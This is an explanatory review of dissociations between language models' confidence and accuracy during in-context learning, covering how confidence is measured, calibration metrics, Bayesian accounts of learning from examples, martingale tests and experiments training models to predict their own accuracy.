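# Dissociations between confidence and competence during in-context learning

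## What confidence, competence and a dissociation between them are

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but material in the prompt can still improve the model's performance on a task. This improvement, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

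Competence here means the model's measured accuracy, the share of a defined set of items it gets right under given conditions. Confidence is a number meant to express how likely the model's answer is to be right, and there are several ways to obtain one. One would ordinarily expect confidence to rise with competence. A dissociation is a change in context that moves the two in opposite directions, or moves one and leaves the other unchanged.

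### Learning from a prompt

*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces the standard illustration, a request for a translation:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
cheese =>
```

The middle line is a shot, which is one worked example with an input and its correct answer. Without that line the prompt is zero-shot, and with k such lines it is k-shot. These terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, whose few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 examples. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3's score, which measures overlap with reference answers, was 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several.

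Some of what is called in-context learning involves little learning. The otter example teaches the model hardly any French. It shows the format and the direction of translation, but the French word for cheese must already be in the model's weights. *The Prompt Report* notes that the GPT-3 paper did not reserve the term for tasks new to the model. So when accuracy rises after a few examples, the model may have learned something new, or the examples may only have shown it which existing skill to apply.

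Learning over an episode works from different material. An episode is one continuous run of turns or tasks in which earlier steps stay in the model's context, and those steps are the model's own attempts, good and bad. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, had GPT-4.1 play the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. After each attempt they put the response back into the prompt together with a numerical reward. In the notation of Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, the context before attempt $t$ is, in its simplest form,

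$$C_t = \big((\tau_1, r_1), (\tau_2, r_2), \dots, (\tau_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\big),$$

where $\tau_i$ is an earlier attempt and $r_i$ its reward. Responses improved as this record grew, and Song and colleagues concluded that the model was doing reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) without any change to its weights.

Kwon and colleagues doubt that rewards drive the improvement. They flipped the rewards so that good attempts carried bad scores, replaced them with random ones, or deleted them, and the improvement curves hardly changed. They also tested models on coding problems, with the same five earlier attempts in every prompt. Of 360 problem-model pairs, 133 improved whether or not the rewards were true, and only 14 improved in a way that depended on true rewards. They interpret episode learning as a special case of learning from examples. Song and colleagues did see performance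 drop without rewards, so the matter is not settled.

The difference between worked examples and episodes matters for confidence whichever side is right. Worked examples include correct answers but don't show how often the model itself succeeds. An episode can show this if the feedback comes from outside the model, which it did not in the Game of 24 runs, where the model scored its own attempts. A model that used such a record could sensibly lower its confidence after a string of failures, even if it had learned nothing about the task.

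### Ways of reading confidence

Logit confidence is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to its chosen answer. When the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, that is one number. For an answer of $L$ tokens, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) multiplies the probabilities of the tokens:

$$\text{logit confidence} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_L,$$

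where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the answer's $i$-th token, given the question, any reasoning it wrote first and the earlier tokens of the answer. A product like this shrinks as answers get longer, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead.

In an experiment with five open models and four question-answering datasets, researchers held every answer and its correctness fixed and changed only the text in front of the answer. The average confidence score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The average was below accuracy in 18 of 20 settings after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. Adding worked examples also changes the text in front of the answer, so a jump in logit confidence may come more from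 instructions and format than from anything about correctness.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) points out that many commercial interfaces return no token probabilities. Often the only measure left is verbalized confidence, a probability or rating that the model states in words when asked. It is easy to obtain but very coarse. Across a dataset of film-review sentences, Qwen3-32B used only eight different values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. Small models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that over 90% of ratings from instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters were near the maximum, whether the answers were right or wrong. A rating stuck near the top of its scale has no room to rise when accuracy does, which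 can be mistaken for a dissociation.

Asking a model to rate its confidence can also change its answer. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) used multiple-choice questions in African languages to compare a prompt that asked for stated confidence with one used to read token probabilities. The two prompts produced the same answer only 73% of the time, so confidence should be compared with accuracy measured under the same prompt. It is also unclear what stated confidence reflects. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the main possibilities are that it is a readout of token probabilities or the product of a separate evaluation of the answer.

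P(True) falls between the two methods. The researcher puts the model's own answer back into a prompt, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability of the token "True". The measured confidence therefore depends on how well the model judges answers, which varies between models. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared P(True) with a score based on the average likelihood of the answer, using ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. P(True) had a lower calibration error (defined below) than the likelihood score for the small model Phi-2 (0.064 versus 0.134), but a higher one for Qwen-1.5B (0.272 versus 0.119).

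Self-consistency measures confidence by having the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and using the share of samples that give the same answer as the score. It needs neither probabilities nor ratings. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, compare this to a theory that people's certainty comes from agreement among the candidate answers they generate. The score doesn't reveal consistent mistakes, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 1.0. Merdjanovska and colleagues drew four samples per question, which quadrupled the computation, and the score could still change only in steps of a quarter.

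A model's confidence can be measured before it attempts a task (in-advance confidence) or after it has answered (after-the-fact confidence). In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) set the reasoning budget to zero for single-step tasks, because a reasoning model could otherwise work out the whole solution in its hidden reasoning before giving its "in-advance" estimate.

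Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models state their confidence both before and after answering. The later ratings were usually more accurate, most clearly in mathematics. But Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. Either way, comparing confidence stated before answering without examples to confidence stated after answering with examples would mix the effect of timing with the effect of the examples.

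### Scoring confidence against accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence should be right.

Suppose a model answers ten questions with no examples in the prompt. It gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and gets five right. With examples in the prompt, it gets seven right. It now gives 0.9 to five answers, all of them right, and 0.7 to the other five, two of them right.

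The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. Positive values mean overconfidence and negative values mean underconfidence. Without examples, the gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With examples, it is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, write it as

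$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(S_b) - \text{conf}(S_b)\big|,$$

where $S_b$ is the set of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the number of answers in all, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. With examples in the prompt, the answers rated 0.9 have an accuracy of 1.0, a difference of 0.1. Those rated 0.7 have an accuracy of 0.4, a difference of 0.3. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2. That is twice the signed gap, because in the signed gap the underconfidence at 0.9 cancels part of the overconfidence at 0.7. ECE allows no such cancelling, but it does not show direction.

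Discrimination (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. In 15 of them, the right answer has 0.9 and the wrong one 0.7. The other six are ties at 0.7 and count as three, so the AUROC is 18/21, or about 0.86. Without examples, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

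The last row of the table adds a variant: the same seven right answers, with a flat 0.8 for everything.

| Condition | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, 0.9 throughout | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Examples, 0.9 or 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| Examples, 0.8 throughout | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The flat 0.8 earns the best ECE of the three, though it is useless for deciding which answers to trust.

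Yang and colleagues also consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$. If its accuracy is $a$, its ECE is $|a - q|$. When the model is overconfident, ECE falls as accuracy rises, even though the model assigns confidence in the same way. Yang and colleagues were concerned with comparing strong and weak models, but the same arithmetic applies to one model with and without examples. A lower ECE after in-context learning is therefore weak evidence that confidence has improved. Few-shot accuracy and calibration error can also rise together.

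### Three patterns

In the table's first two rows, accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.8. This is a dissociation because the averages move in opposite directions, but the signed gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 and the other two scores also improve. An overconfident model that is getting better at a task may have to become less confident to be calibrated, so opposite movement is not in itself a fault. It is a fault when the change is reversed, with accuracy falling from 0.7 to 0.5 while confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Distinguishing a correction from a failure requires the starting levels as well as the directions.

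Sometimes average accuracy changes while average confidence does not, or the reverse. If accuracy rose from 0.5 to 0.7 while confidence stayed at 0.9, the signed gap would halve, and a reader who saw only the gap might conclude that the model had become better at assessing itself, even though its confidence had not changed. Added context can also make the model more confident without making it more accurate.

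Confidence can also stop separating right answers from wrong ones while both averages stay the same, as between the table's last two rows. Strictly, this is not a dissociation, because it concerns how confidence ranks answers within one condition. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found a clear case in GPT-4-turbo, a 2024 model. On questions about causal judgement, its accuracy was 0.72 when its stated confidence was at least 95 out of 100, and 0.71 when it was lower.

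Rahnev (2026) makes the same distinction in research on people, in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*. Noise makes individual ratings less informative, but it averages out over many trials, so it does not reliably make confidence higher in one condition than in another. Studies that report only averages will therefore miss a loss of discrimination, while those that report only AUROC will miss a uniform shift, because subtracting 0.2 from every rating does not change their ranking.

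### Dissociations in people

Long before language models existed, psychologists compared people's average confidence with their average accuracy and found many cases of overconfidence and underconfidence. According to Rahnev, we can learn little from such findings about how people arrive at a confidence rating, because a general habit of giving high or low ratings can often explain them. A constant habit would shift ratings in the same direction in every condition, so it cannot explain cases where people are more confident in the condition where they do worse.

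Perhaps the first example of such a dissociation is Tulving's 1981 experiment, which Zawadzka, Higham and Hanczakowski (2017) describe in *Confidence in forced-choice recognition*. Participants studied halves of pictures, then saw pairs of halves and picked the one they had studied. The wrong option was either the other half of the same picture or the unseen half of a different picture they had studied. People were more accurate when both halves came from the same picture, but more confident when they came from different pictures. Heathcote, Freeman and colleagues (2009), in *A dissociation between similarity effects in episodic face recognition*, found the same pattern with faces.

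Many later dissociations involve what happened before the current item. Rahnev reviews experiments in which an easier preceding trial raised confidence on the next one without changing accuracy, even when the two trials had different tasks. In another experiment, participants received false feedback during training that they were doing better or worse than others. The feedback changed their confidence in the later test but not their accuracy.

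A crossover like Tulving's can arise even when confidence and choice draw on the same information. In one explanation, which Zawadzka and colleagues credit to Clark, people compare how strongly they remember each option and base both choice and confidence on the difference. Two halves of one picture share features, so the difference varies less from trial to trial. A smaller spread around the same average means fewer trials on which the wrong half is remembered more strongly, so accuracy is higher, but also fewer trials with a very large difference, so confidence is lower.

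Zawadzka and colleagues favour another account, in which confidence depends only on the memory evidence for the chosen option. In their experiments with words, confidence was higher when the evidence for the rejected option was stronger, the opposite of what would be expected if confidence came from comparing the evidence for the two options. Both accounts can explain a dissociation, and choosing between them required a further experiment designed so that their predictions differed.

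## The view that confidence follows what the model has learned

The simplest view of confidence in language models is that what a model learns from its prompt determines both its answer and how much probability it gives that answer. If so, accuracy and confidence should rise together when examples teach the model something. The most developed argument for this view treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

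### Examples as evidence about the task

The argument goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They note that a document usually keeps to one pattern. A short biography, for example, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. A model in training can predict the next token better if it infers which pattern the document follows. The same inference helps with a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The examples show that the task is to give nationalities, and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

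Let $\theta$ be a possible task, $S_n$ the $n$ examples in the prompt and $x$ the new input. Each task has a prior probability $p(\theta)$, which comes from training. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior probability, which takes account of the prompt:

$$p(\theta \mid S_n, x) = \frac{p(S_n, x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(S_n, x \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')}.$$

The predictive probability of an answer $y$ is the average of what the different tasks imply, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

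$$p(y \mid S_n, x) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid S_n, x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid S_n, x).$$

(Xie and colleagues use an integral instead of a sum, to allow for a continuous range of tasks.)

If $y$ is the answer the model chooses, the predictive probability is its logit confidence. With few examples, many tasks remain plausible, and the probability is split among their answers. As examples are added, the posterior concentrates on one task, so the model is more likely to choose the right answer and gives it more probability. If the model's assumptions about tasks are true, its confidence is calibrated on average. A misleading example can still lower confidence, and on a noisy task confidence will level off below 1, but on average accuracy will fall or level off too.

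We have good reason to expect training to push models in this direction. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on artificial languages, with a new language for every sequence. Because no language repeats, the model can predict well only by inferring the current language from the tokens so far. The predictor with the lowest possible training loss is the average in the second formula, and its predictions sharpen as the sequence gets longer.

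Xie and colleagues proved a more limited result about accuracy. As the number of examples grows without limit, the model's top answer becomes the most likely one under the true task. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the model can represent the true task and that the examples distinguish it from other tasks clearly enough to outweigh the oddity of a prompt that strings unrelated examples together, which ordinary text rarely does. It doesn't guarantee that the model gives its top answer the right probability.

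They also trained small models on artificial text generated from five hidden patterns. Accuracy rose as they added examples to the prompt, up to 64. It did not rise when the training text had only one pattern, or when the prompts followed patterns absent from training. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, perhaps because the unfamiliar prompt format initially interfered with the models' predictions. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that none of this proves that models treat ordinary prompts in a Bayesian way, which can only be determined by measuring real models.

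### Early evidence from real models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Almost all their tests used pretrained models, which had been trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they used the probability the model gave each answer letter to compute the ECE. The ECE was fairly low without examples, fell with five examples in the prompt, and was generally lower for larger models.

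We would expect this if the examples taught the models the task and their confidence followed. But a lower ECE is weak evidence that confidence has improved, and some other few-shot studies conflict with this one. Kadavath and colleagues themselves saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks.

The examples seem to have played a different role in their P(True) results, mainly teaching the models how high their ratings should be and only secondarily which of their answers were right. Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples of answers marked true or false, calibration was much better, but AUROC improved less.

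A third experiment gives the view better support. Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right. They called this P(IK), for "I know". The training questions came with no supporting material. When they asked the largest model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It was 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

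Hints for mathematical word problems had similar effects. P(IK) generally rose as the researchers revealed more of a correct hint. Incorrect hints partly fooled the model but led to lower scores than correct ones, and hints for other problems reduced P(IK). The score therefore depended on the content of the added text, not just its presence. Because the score was specially trained, the experiment shows that a model's internal state holds information about whether the context helps, but not that ordinary confidence uses that information.

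These results are also old, and assistants get a great deal of training after pretraining. Kadavath and colleagues tested early models trained further on human feedback and found them very poorly calibrated. Flattening the models' probabilities by a fixed amount largely solved the problem on three tests. That would make sense if the extra training had exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. But they warned that more intensive training might do damage that such a simple correction couldn't repair.

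### Raising confidence to raise accuracy

If confidence reflects how well a model has understood the task, raising it in the right way might improve the answers. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) tried this in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*. They used the probabilities that the model gave to the correct answers in the worked examples as it read the prompt, rather than its confidence in the new answer, which might be wrong. Each example's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its answer's tokens, as in Kim and Kang's measure of confidence. The overall measure gives a weight of 0.6 to the average of these scores, 0.3 to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, and 0.1 to any increases in the score from one example to the next. They then made small changes to the examples' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and kept the changes that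 raised the measure. They did not change the wording of the prompt or the model's weights.

The test was ICLEval, a set of 12 tasks built on meaningless strings, so a model has to learn from the examples and cannot rely on facts it already knows. Average accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.71 for Llama 3.1-8B, from 0.65 to 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.45 to 0.48 for Gemma 2-2B, and did not fall on any task. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because accuracy increased when the researchers raised the models' confidence.

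Confidence did not always follow what the model had learned. On two tasks that required exact copying, confidence in the examples rose but accuracy stayed the same in all three models. On a task about spotting duplicates, Qwen's confidence rose a lot, but its accuracy rose only from 0.73 to 0.75. Saglam and Kalogerias think the model had already learned the task and was only becoming more confident that the answer would be either "True" or "False". Across the 12 tasks, gains in confidence correlated with gains in accuracy for Llama and Gemma. For Qwen, the correlation was significant only after Saglam and Kalogerias excluded the duplicates task and another task on which accuracy was already perfect.

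The part of the measure that rewards growing confidence from example to example is closest to the Bayesian account. Removing it made the least difference, but its weight was only 0.1, so the effect was bound to be small.

### Sound arithmetic on a false assumption

A clear dissociation would not necessarily refute the view, because a model can learn correctly from its examples, given its assumptions, even if some of those assumptions are false.

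In an invented example, a model has to label red and blue items "yes" or "no". It assumes that one of two equally likely rules holds and that labels follow that rule 90% of the time. Under rule A, red items get "yes" and blue items get "no". Rule B is the reverse. In fact, every label is a coin flip, both in the 16 examples and in the test.

Let $d$ be the number of labels that fit rule A minus the number that fit rule B. Each label that fits A multiplies the odds on A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so

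$$P(A) = \frac{9^d}{9^d + 1}, \qquad P(\text{next label fits } A) = 0.1 + 0.8\,P(A).$$

If the 16 labels split evenly, the model has learned nothing and its confidence is 0.50. If they split 9 to 7, $d = 2$, the odds are 81 to 1 and confidence is 0.89. If the split is more lopsided, confidence is about 0.90. Coin flips produce an even split 20% of the time, a 9–7 split 35% of the time and a more lopsided one 45% of the time, so mean confidence is about 0.82. Accuracy is still 0.50, because the label being predicted is also a coin flip.

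The table compares this with a case in which the model's assumption is true.

| Examples | One rule holds: confidence | One rule holds: accuracy | Coin flips: confidence | Coin flips: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The calculation is the same in both cases, and the only mistake is assuming that one of the rules holds. Suppose the model instead began by treating rule A, rule B and no rule as equally likely. After 16 coin-flip labels, its mean confidence would be only about 0.53, because a 9–7 split is far more likely from a coin than from a rule followed 90% of the time.

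One condition of Xie and colleagues' theorem is that the true task is among those the model can represent, and the example violates it. A model in this position has a real but mistaken expectation, which would fit the finding that models tend to act on the confidence they state.

This defence can explain too much, because one can invent a false assumption to account for almost any case of overconfidence. No one can look up what a model assumes, either. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that training sets the balance between prior and evidence implicitly, with no direct way to control it. The view therefore needs a test that doesn't require knowing the model's assumptions.

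### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, proposed such a test. It applies to data whose order doesn't matter, such as repeated flips of one coin. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips. It then generates more flips itself, and each goes back into the prompt. These made-up flips contain no new information about the coin. In any single run they may shift the model's predictions, but averaged over many runs they should not. If $z_{1:n}$ is the observed data and $Z_{n+k}$ is an observation $k$ steps later, then for every $k$

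$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n}).$$

This is called the martingale property, after the mathematical term for a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value.

The invented model above passes this test. After one label that fits rule A, it gives a probability of 0.82 that the next label will also fit A. If it generates such a label, the probability rises to 0.89, and if it generates the opposite label, the probability falls back to 0.50. The average is 0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.82, the same as the original probability. The test checks whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another, and a model can pass it while being badly overconfident about the world.

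Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 flips after seeing 50, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. The models failed more often when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a test that used short descriptions of patients.

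They also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the right rate with more flips. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

The failures in long runs are the least surprising because, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, a small chance of going off track at each step adds up. With a 1% chance per step, 63% of 100-step runs would go wrong somewhere. This accumulation doesn't explain the failures in short runs.

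A failed test rules out the defence based on false assumptions, or at least narrows it. No assumptions, true or false, could produce such predictions if they treat the examples as interchangeable. But a model might assume that order matters, as it does in most text. Someone who suspects that the coin is changing can reasonably make different predictions for the next flip and the 100th. Falck and colleagues would still count this as a fault when the data plainly have no meaningful order, as with patients in a randomised trial.

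A related test avoids the problem of order by tracking the model's belief about one fixed question. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether the model's current belief predicts the direction of its next change. A Bayesian's belief should not, because it should already account for any change that could be predicted. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same measure to AI agents and distinguishes two failures. If high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, the agent is becoming entrenched. If beliefs tend to swing back, it has been overreacting to evidence.

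### How far from Bayesian?

In the main reply to Falck and colleagues, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models fail the test but question how much the failure matters. They measured the extra loss, in bits, from using a model's probabilities instead of the exact Bayesian ones. After 256 random zeros and ones, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. They mixed in 1% uniform guessing to rule out infinite losses. For comparison, a predictor that gives 58% to an event whose Bayesian probability is 50% loses about 0.02 bits.

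By that stage, counting past frequencies does just as well, so the match is weak evidence that the models predict as a Bayesian would. The shorter sequences provide stronger evidence, because after a single symbol from an alphabet of four, pure counting gives zero probability to the other three. The models gave some probability to symbols they hadn't seen, as a Bayesian would, and their predictions were much closer to the Bayesian ones than to those from counting.

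Chlon and colleagues traced the remaining sensitivity to order to positional encoding, which represents each token's position. Small models they trained without it gave the same predictions whatever the order. But order explains little of the miscalibration on harder material, and a model that is nearly Bayesian about random digits can still be very poorly calibrated on mathematics questions. On multiple-choice questions made from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaging over eight orderings of the examples reduced ECE only from 0.320 to 0.310, with accuracy near 0.43.

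Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, attribute most of the models' error to their starting assumptions. Before seeing any flips, every model they tested gave heads a higher probability than tails. Models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% when the prompt stated a different bias. Including example flips in the prompt corrected the estimates better than stating the bias did, and as few as three flips made a clear difference.

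But the models also discounted older flips. Gupta and colleagues described this with two running totals, $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails. At each flip, both totals are multiplied by a factor $\gamma$, and then 1 is added to the total for the side that came up. The predicted chance of heads is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A standard Bayesian who believes the coin's bias is constant has $\gamma = 1$. The best fit was 0.88 for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. At these values, the total weight of past flips levels off at about eight flips for the first model and two for the second, however many flips the prompt contains. Discounting was useful in this experiment because the coin switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through. If the bias were constant, discounting would make predictions swing with the last few flips long after there was enough evidence to settle them.

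*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) did use fixed coins, and showed seven open models 100 flips one at a time in a conversation. After $t$ flips with $h$ heads, a Bayesian who began with no preference would put the chance of heads at $(1+h)/(2+t)$. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger models distinguished the coins better, but their predictions were often near 0 or 1 when the Bayesian figure was much more moderate.

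A false assumption is a less convincing explanation here, since predicting a coin with a fixed bias is about the simplest possible task. The results also look very different from the tiny gaps that Chlon and colleagues found, even though both groups tested the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. One group used bare strings of digits, and the other used a conversation with questions. Whether a model updates like a Bayesian evidently depends on how the evidence is presented. None of these coin and digit experiments used a model released after 2024, so current models may behave differently.

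Samanta and colleagues also had models read a series of film ratings, infer which of four types of user had given them, and predict that user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the user type more accurately, but their predictions did not reliably improve to match. In the Bayesian account, everything a model infers about the task directly affects the probability of its answer, but these models apparently did not use some of what they had inferred when making their predictions.

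## The view that confidence follows how settled the answer is, not whether it is right

On the second view, confidence measures how much of the model's probability falls on one answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is therefore as confident as one that gives the right answer every time. Confidence matches correctness only where the model's favoured answer is usually right.

Almost by definition, logit confidence and self-consistency follow how settled the answer is. Stated ratings, P(True) and specially trained estimates do not have to, so the view is a substantive claim about them.

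### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found a way to tell whether confidence follows accuracy or concentration. They used multiple-choice questions, which the models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the probabilities of the option letters gave both quantities exactly. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its output consistency is

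$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $M$ is the number of options, $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if it favours the right option and 0.01 if it favours a wrong one. An even spread has a consistency of 0 and an accuracy of 0.25. A graph of consistency against accuracy is therefore U-shaped, with its low point near chance. A confidence score that has the same U shape when plotted against accuracy is following consistency, while one that rises in a straight line is following accuracy.

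Yax and colleagues trained ten open-weight models on academic questions from MMLU-Pro, medical questions from MedMCQA, and arithmetic problems that they generated themselves. The academic and arithmetic questions came in versions with four and ten options, which made five datasets. The researchers added a small set of trainable weights to each model, along with a probe that turns the network's internal state into a single number. They trained both to predict the model's accuracy on a question before it answered. They held out whole topics for testing, so a model trained on biology, law and physics, for example, was tested on history and philosophy.

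Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 on the held-out topics, though some of the gain may come from using a probe instead of a stated rating.

The trained estimates did not follow accuracy everywhere. For Qwen3.5-9B on held-out medical topics, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and showed the U shape. They were high for many questions that the model reliably got wrong, and they never fell below 25%, the success rate of a blind guess, although the model's accuracy often did. On held-out arithmetic with four options, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

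The likely reason is that the held-out arithmetic was much closer to the training questions. It was easy multiplication, and the models had trained on easy addition and harder multiplication. The held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, were not as similar to anything in the training set. To check this, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets. The table gives the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so negative values mean that confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

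| Training questions | Test questions | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic or medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | All datasets | −0.13 |

Confidence tracked consistency before it tracked accuracy, and only the link with consistency carried over to new subjects. On every dataset, the correlation between confidence and consistency peaked early in training. On academic and medical questions, confidence later came to match accuracy almost perfectly for the training questions, but on held-out topics it stayed closer to consistency.

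The probe sat at the end of the network, where the answer probabilities are about to be computed, so it might just have been reading them off. To test this, Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the probe in the middle of the network. Confidence still followed consistency on academic and medical questions. On arithmetic, the advantage for accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.02.

It may seem odd that models trained to predict accuracy should end up following something else. But suppose a predictor can see how concentrated the answers are and cannot see whether the favoured one is right. If a share $s$ of the favoured answers in the example above are right, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average accuracy,

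$$0.97\,s + 0.01\,(1 - s).$$

With $s = 0.8$ this is 0.78, far above the 0.25 for an even spread, so the predictor should give higher numbers to more concentrated answers. Its number for a concentrated answer should fall below 0.25 only if $s$ is below 0.25, meaning that firm answers are right less often than guesses. On a set of trick questions with $s = 0.1$, the best prediction would be 0.11, and a predictor that had learned from ordinary questions would be badly overconfident.

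### From training to context

These experiments changed the models' weights, which left the trained networks unable to answer questions. Every prompt was zero-shot, so no model learned anything from its context. The results show that information about consistency is available inside a model before it answers, and that a trained estimate relies on this information when the subject is unfamiliar. They don't show that ordinary stated confidence also relies on it. Where a model is fairly competent, consistency and accuracy are correlated, so ratings that closely followed one would also have some correlation with the other. A correlation of 0.04 suggests that the untrained ratings followed neither.

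The results also don't show that examples in a prompt work like examples in training, but they do suggest what to look for. Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. The model has access to its own consistency on any question, but to learn its accuracy it needs a record of how it has done on similar questions, much as an outside observer would. Only one of the two kinds of context described earlier, an episode with outside feedback, supplies such a record. If the comparison holds for learning in context, worked examples should affect confidence mainly by making answers more or less concentrated, and a model could learn only from feedback that its firm answers in some area tend to be wrong.

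### Equal accuracy, different confidence

Two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. For example, one may rely on partial memory of the facts while another works out the answers from a supplied document. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (ICML 2026) compares confidence across such cases, including smaller models, models with partly degraded memory, reasoning cut short or weights stored at lower precision, and models that answer from evidence.

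Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration and overconfidence. Partial or outdated memory made models much more overconfident than complete ignorance or reasoning from evidence did. Within narrow ranges of damage, a model lost much of its ability but remained highly confident.

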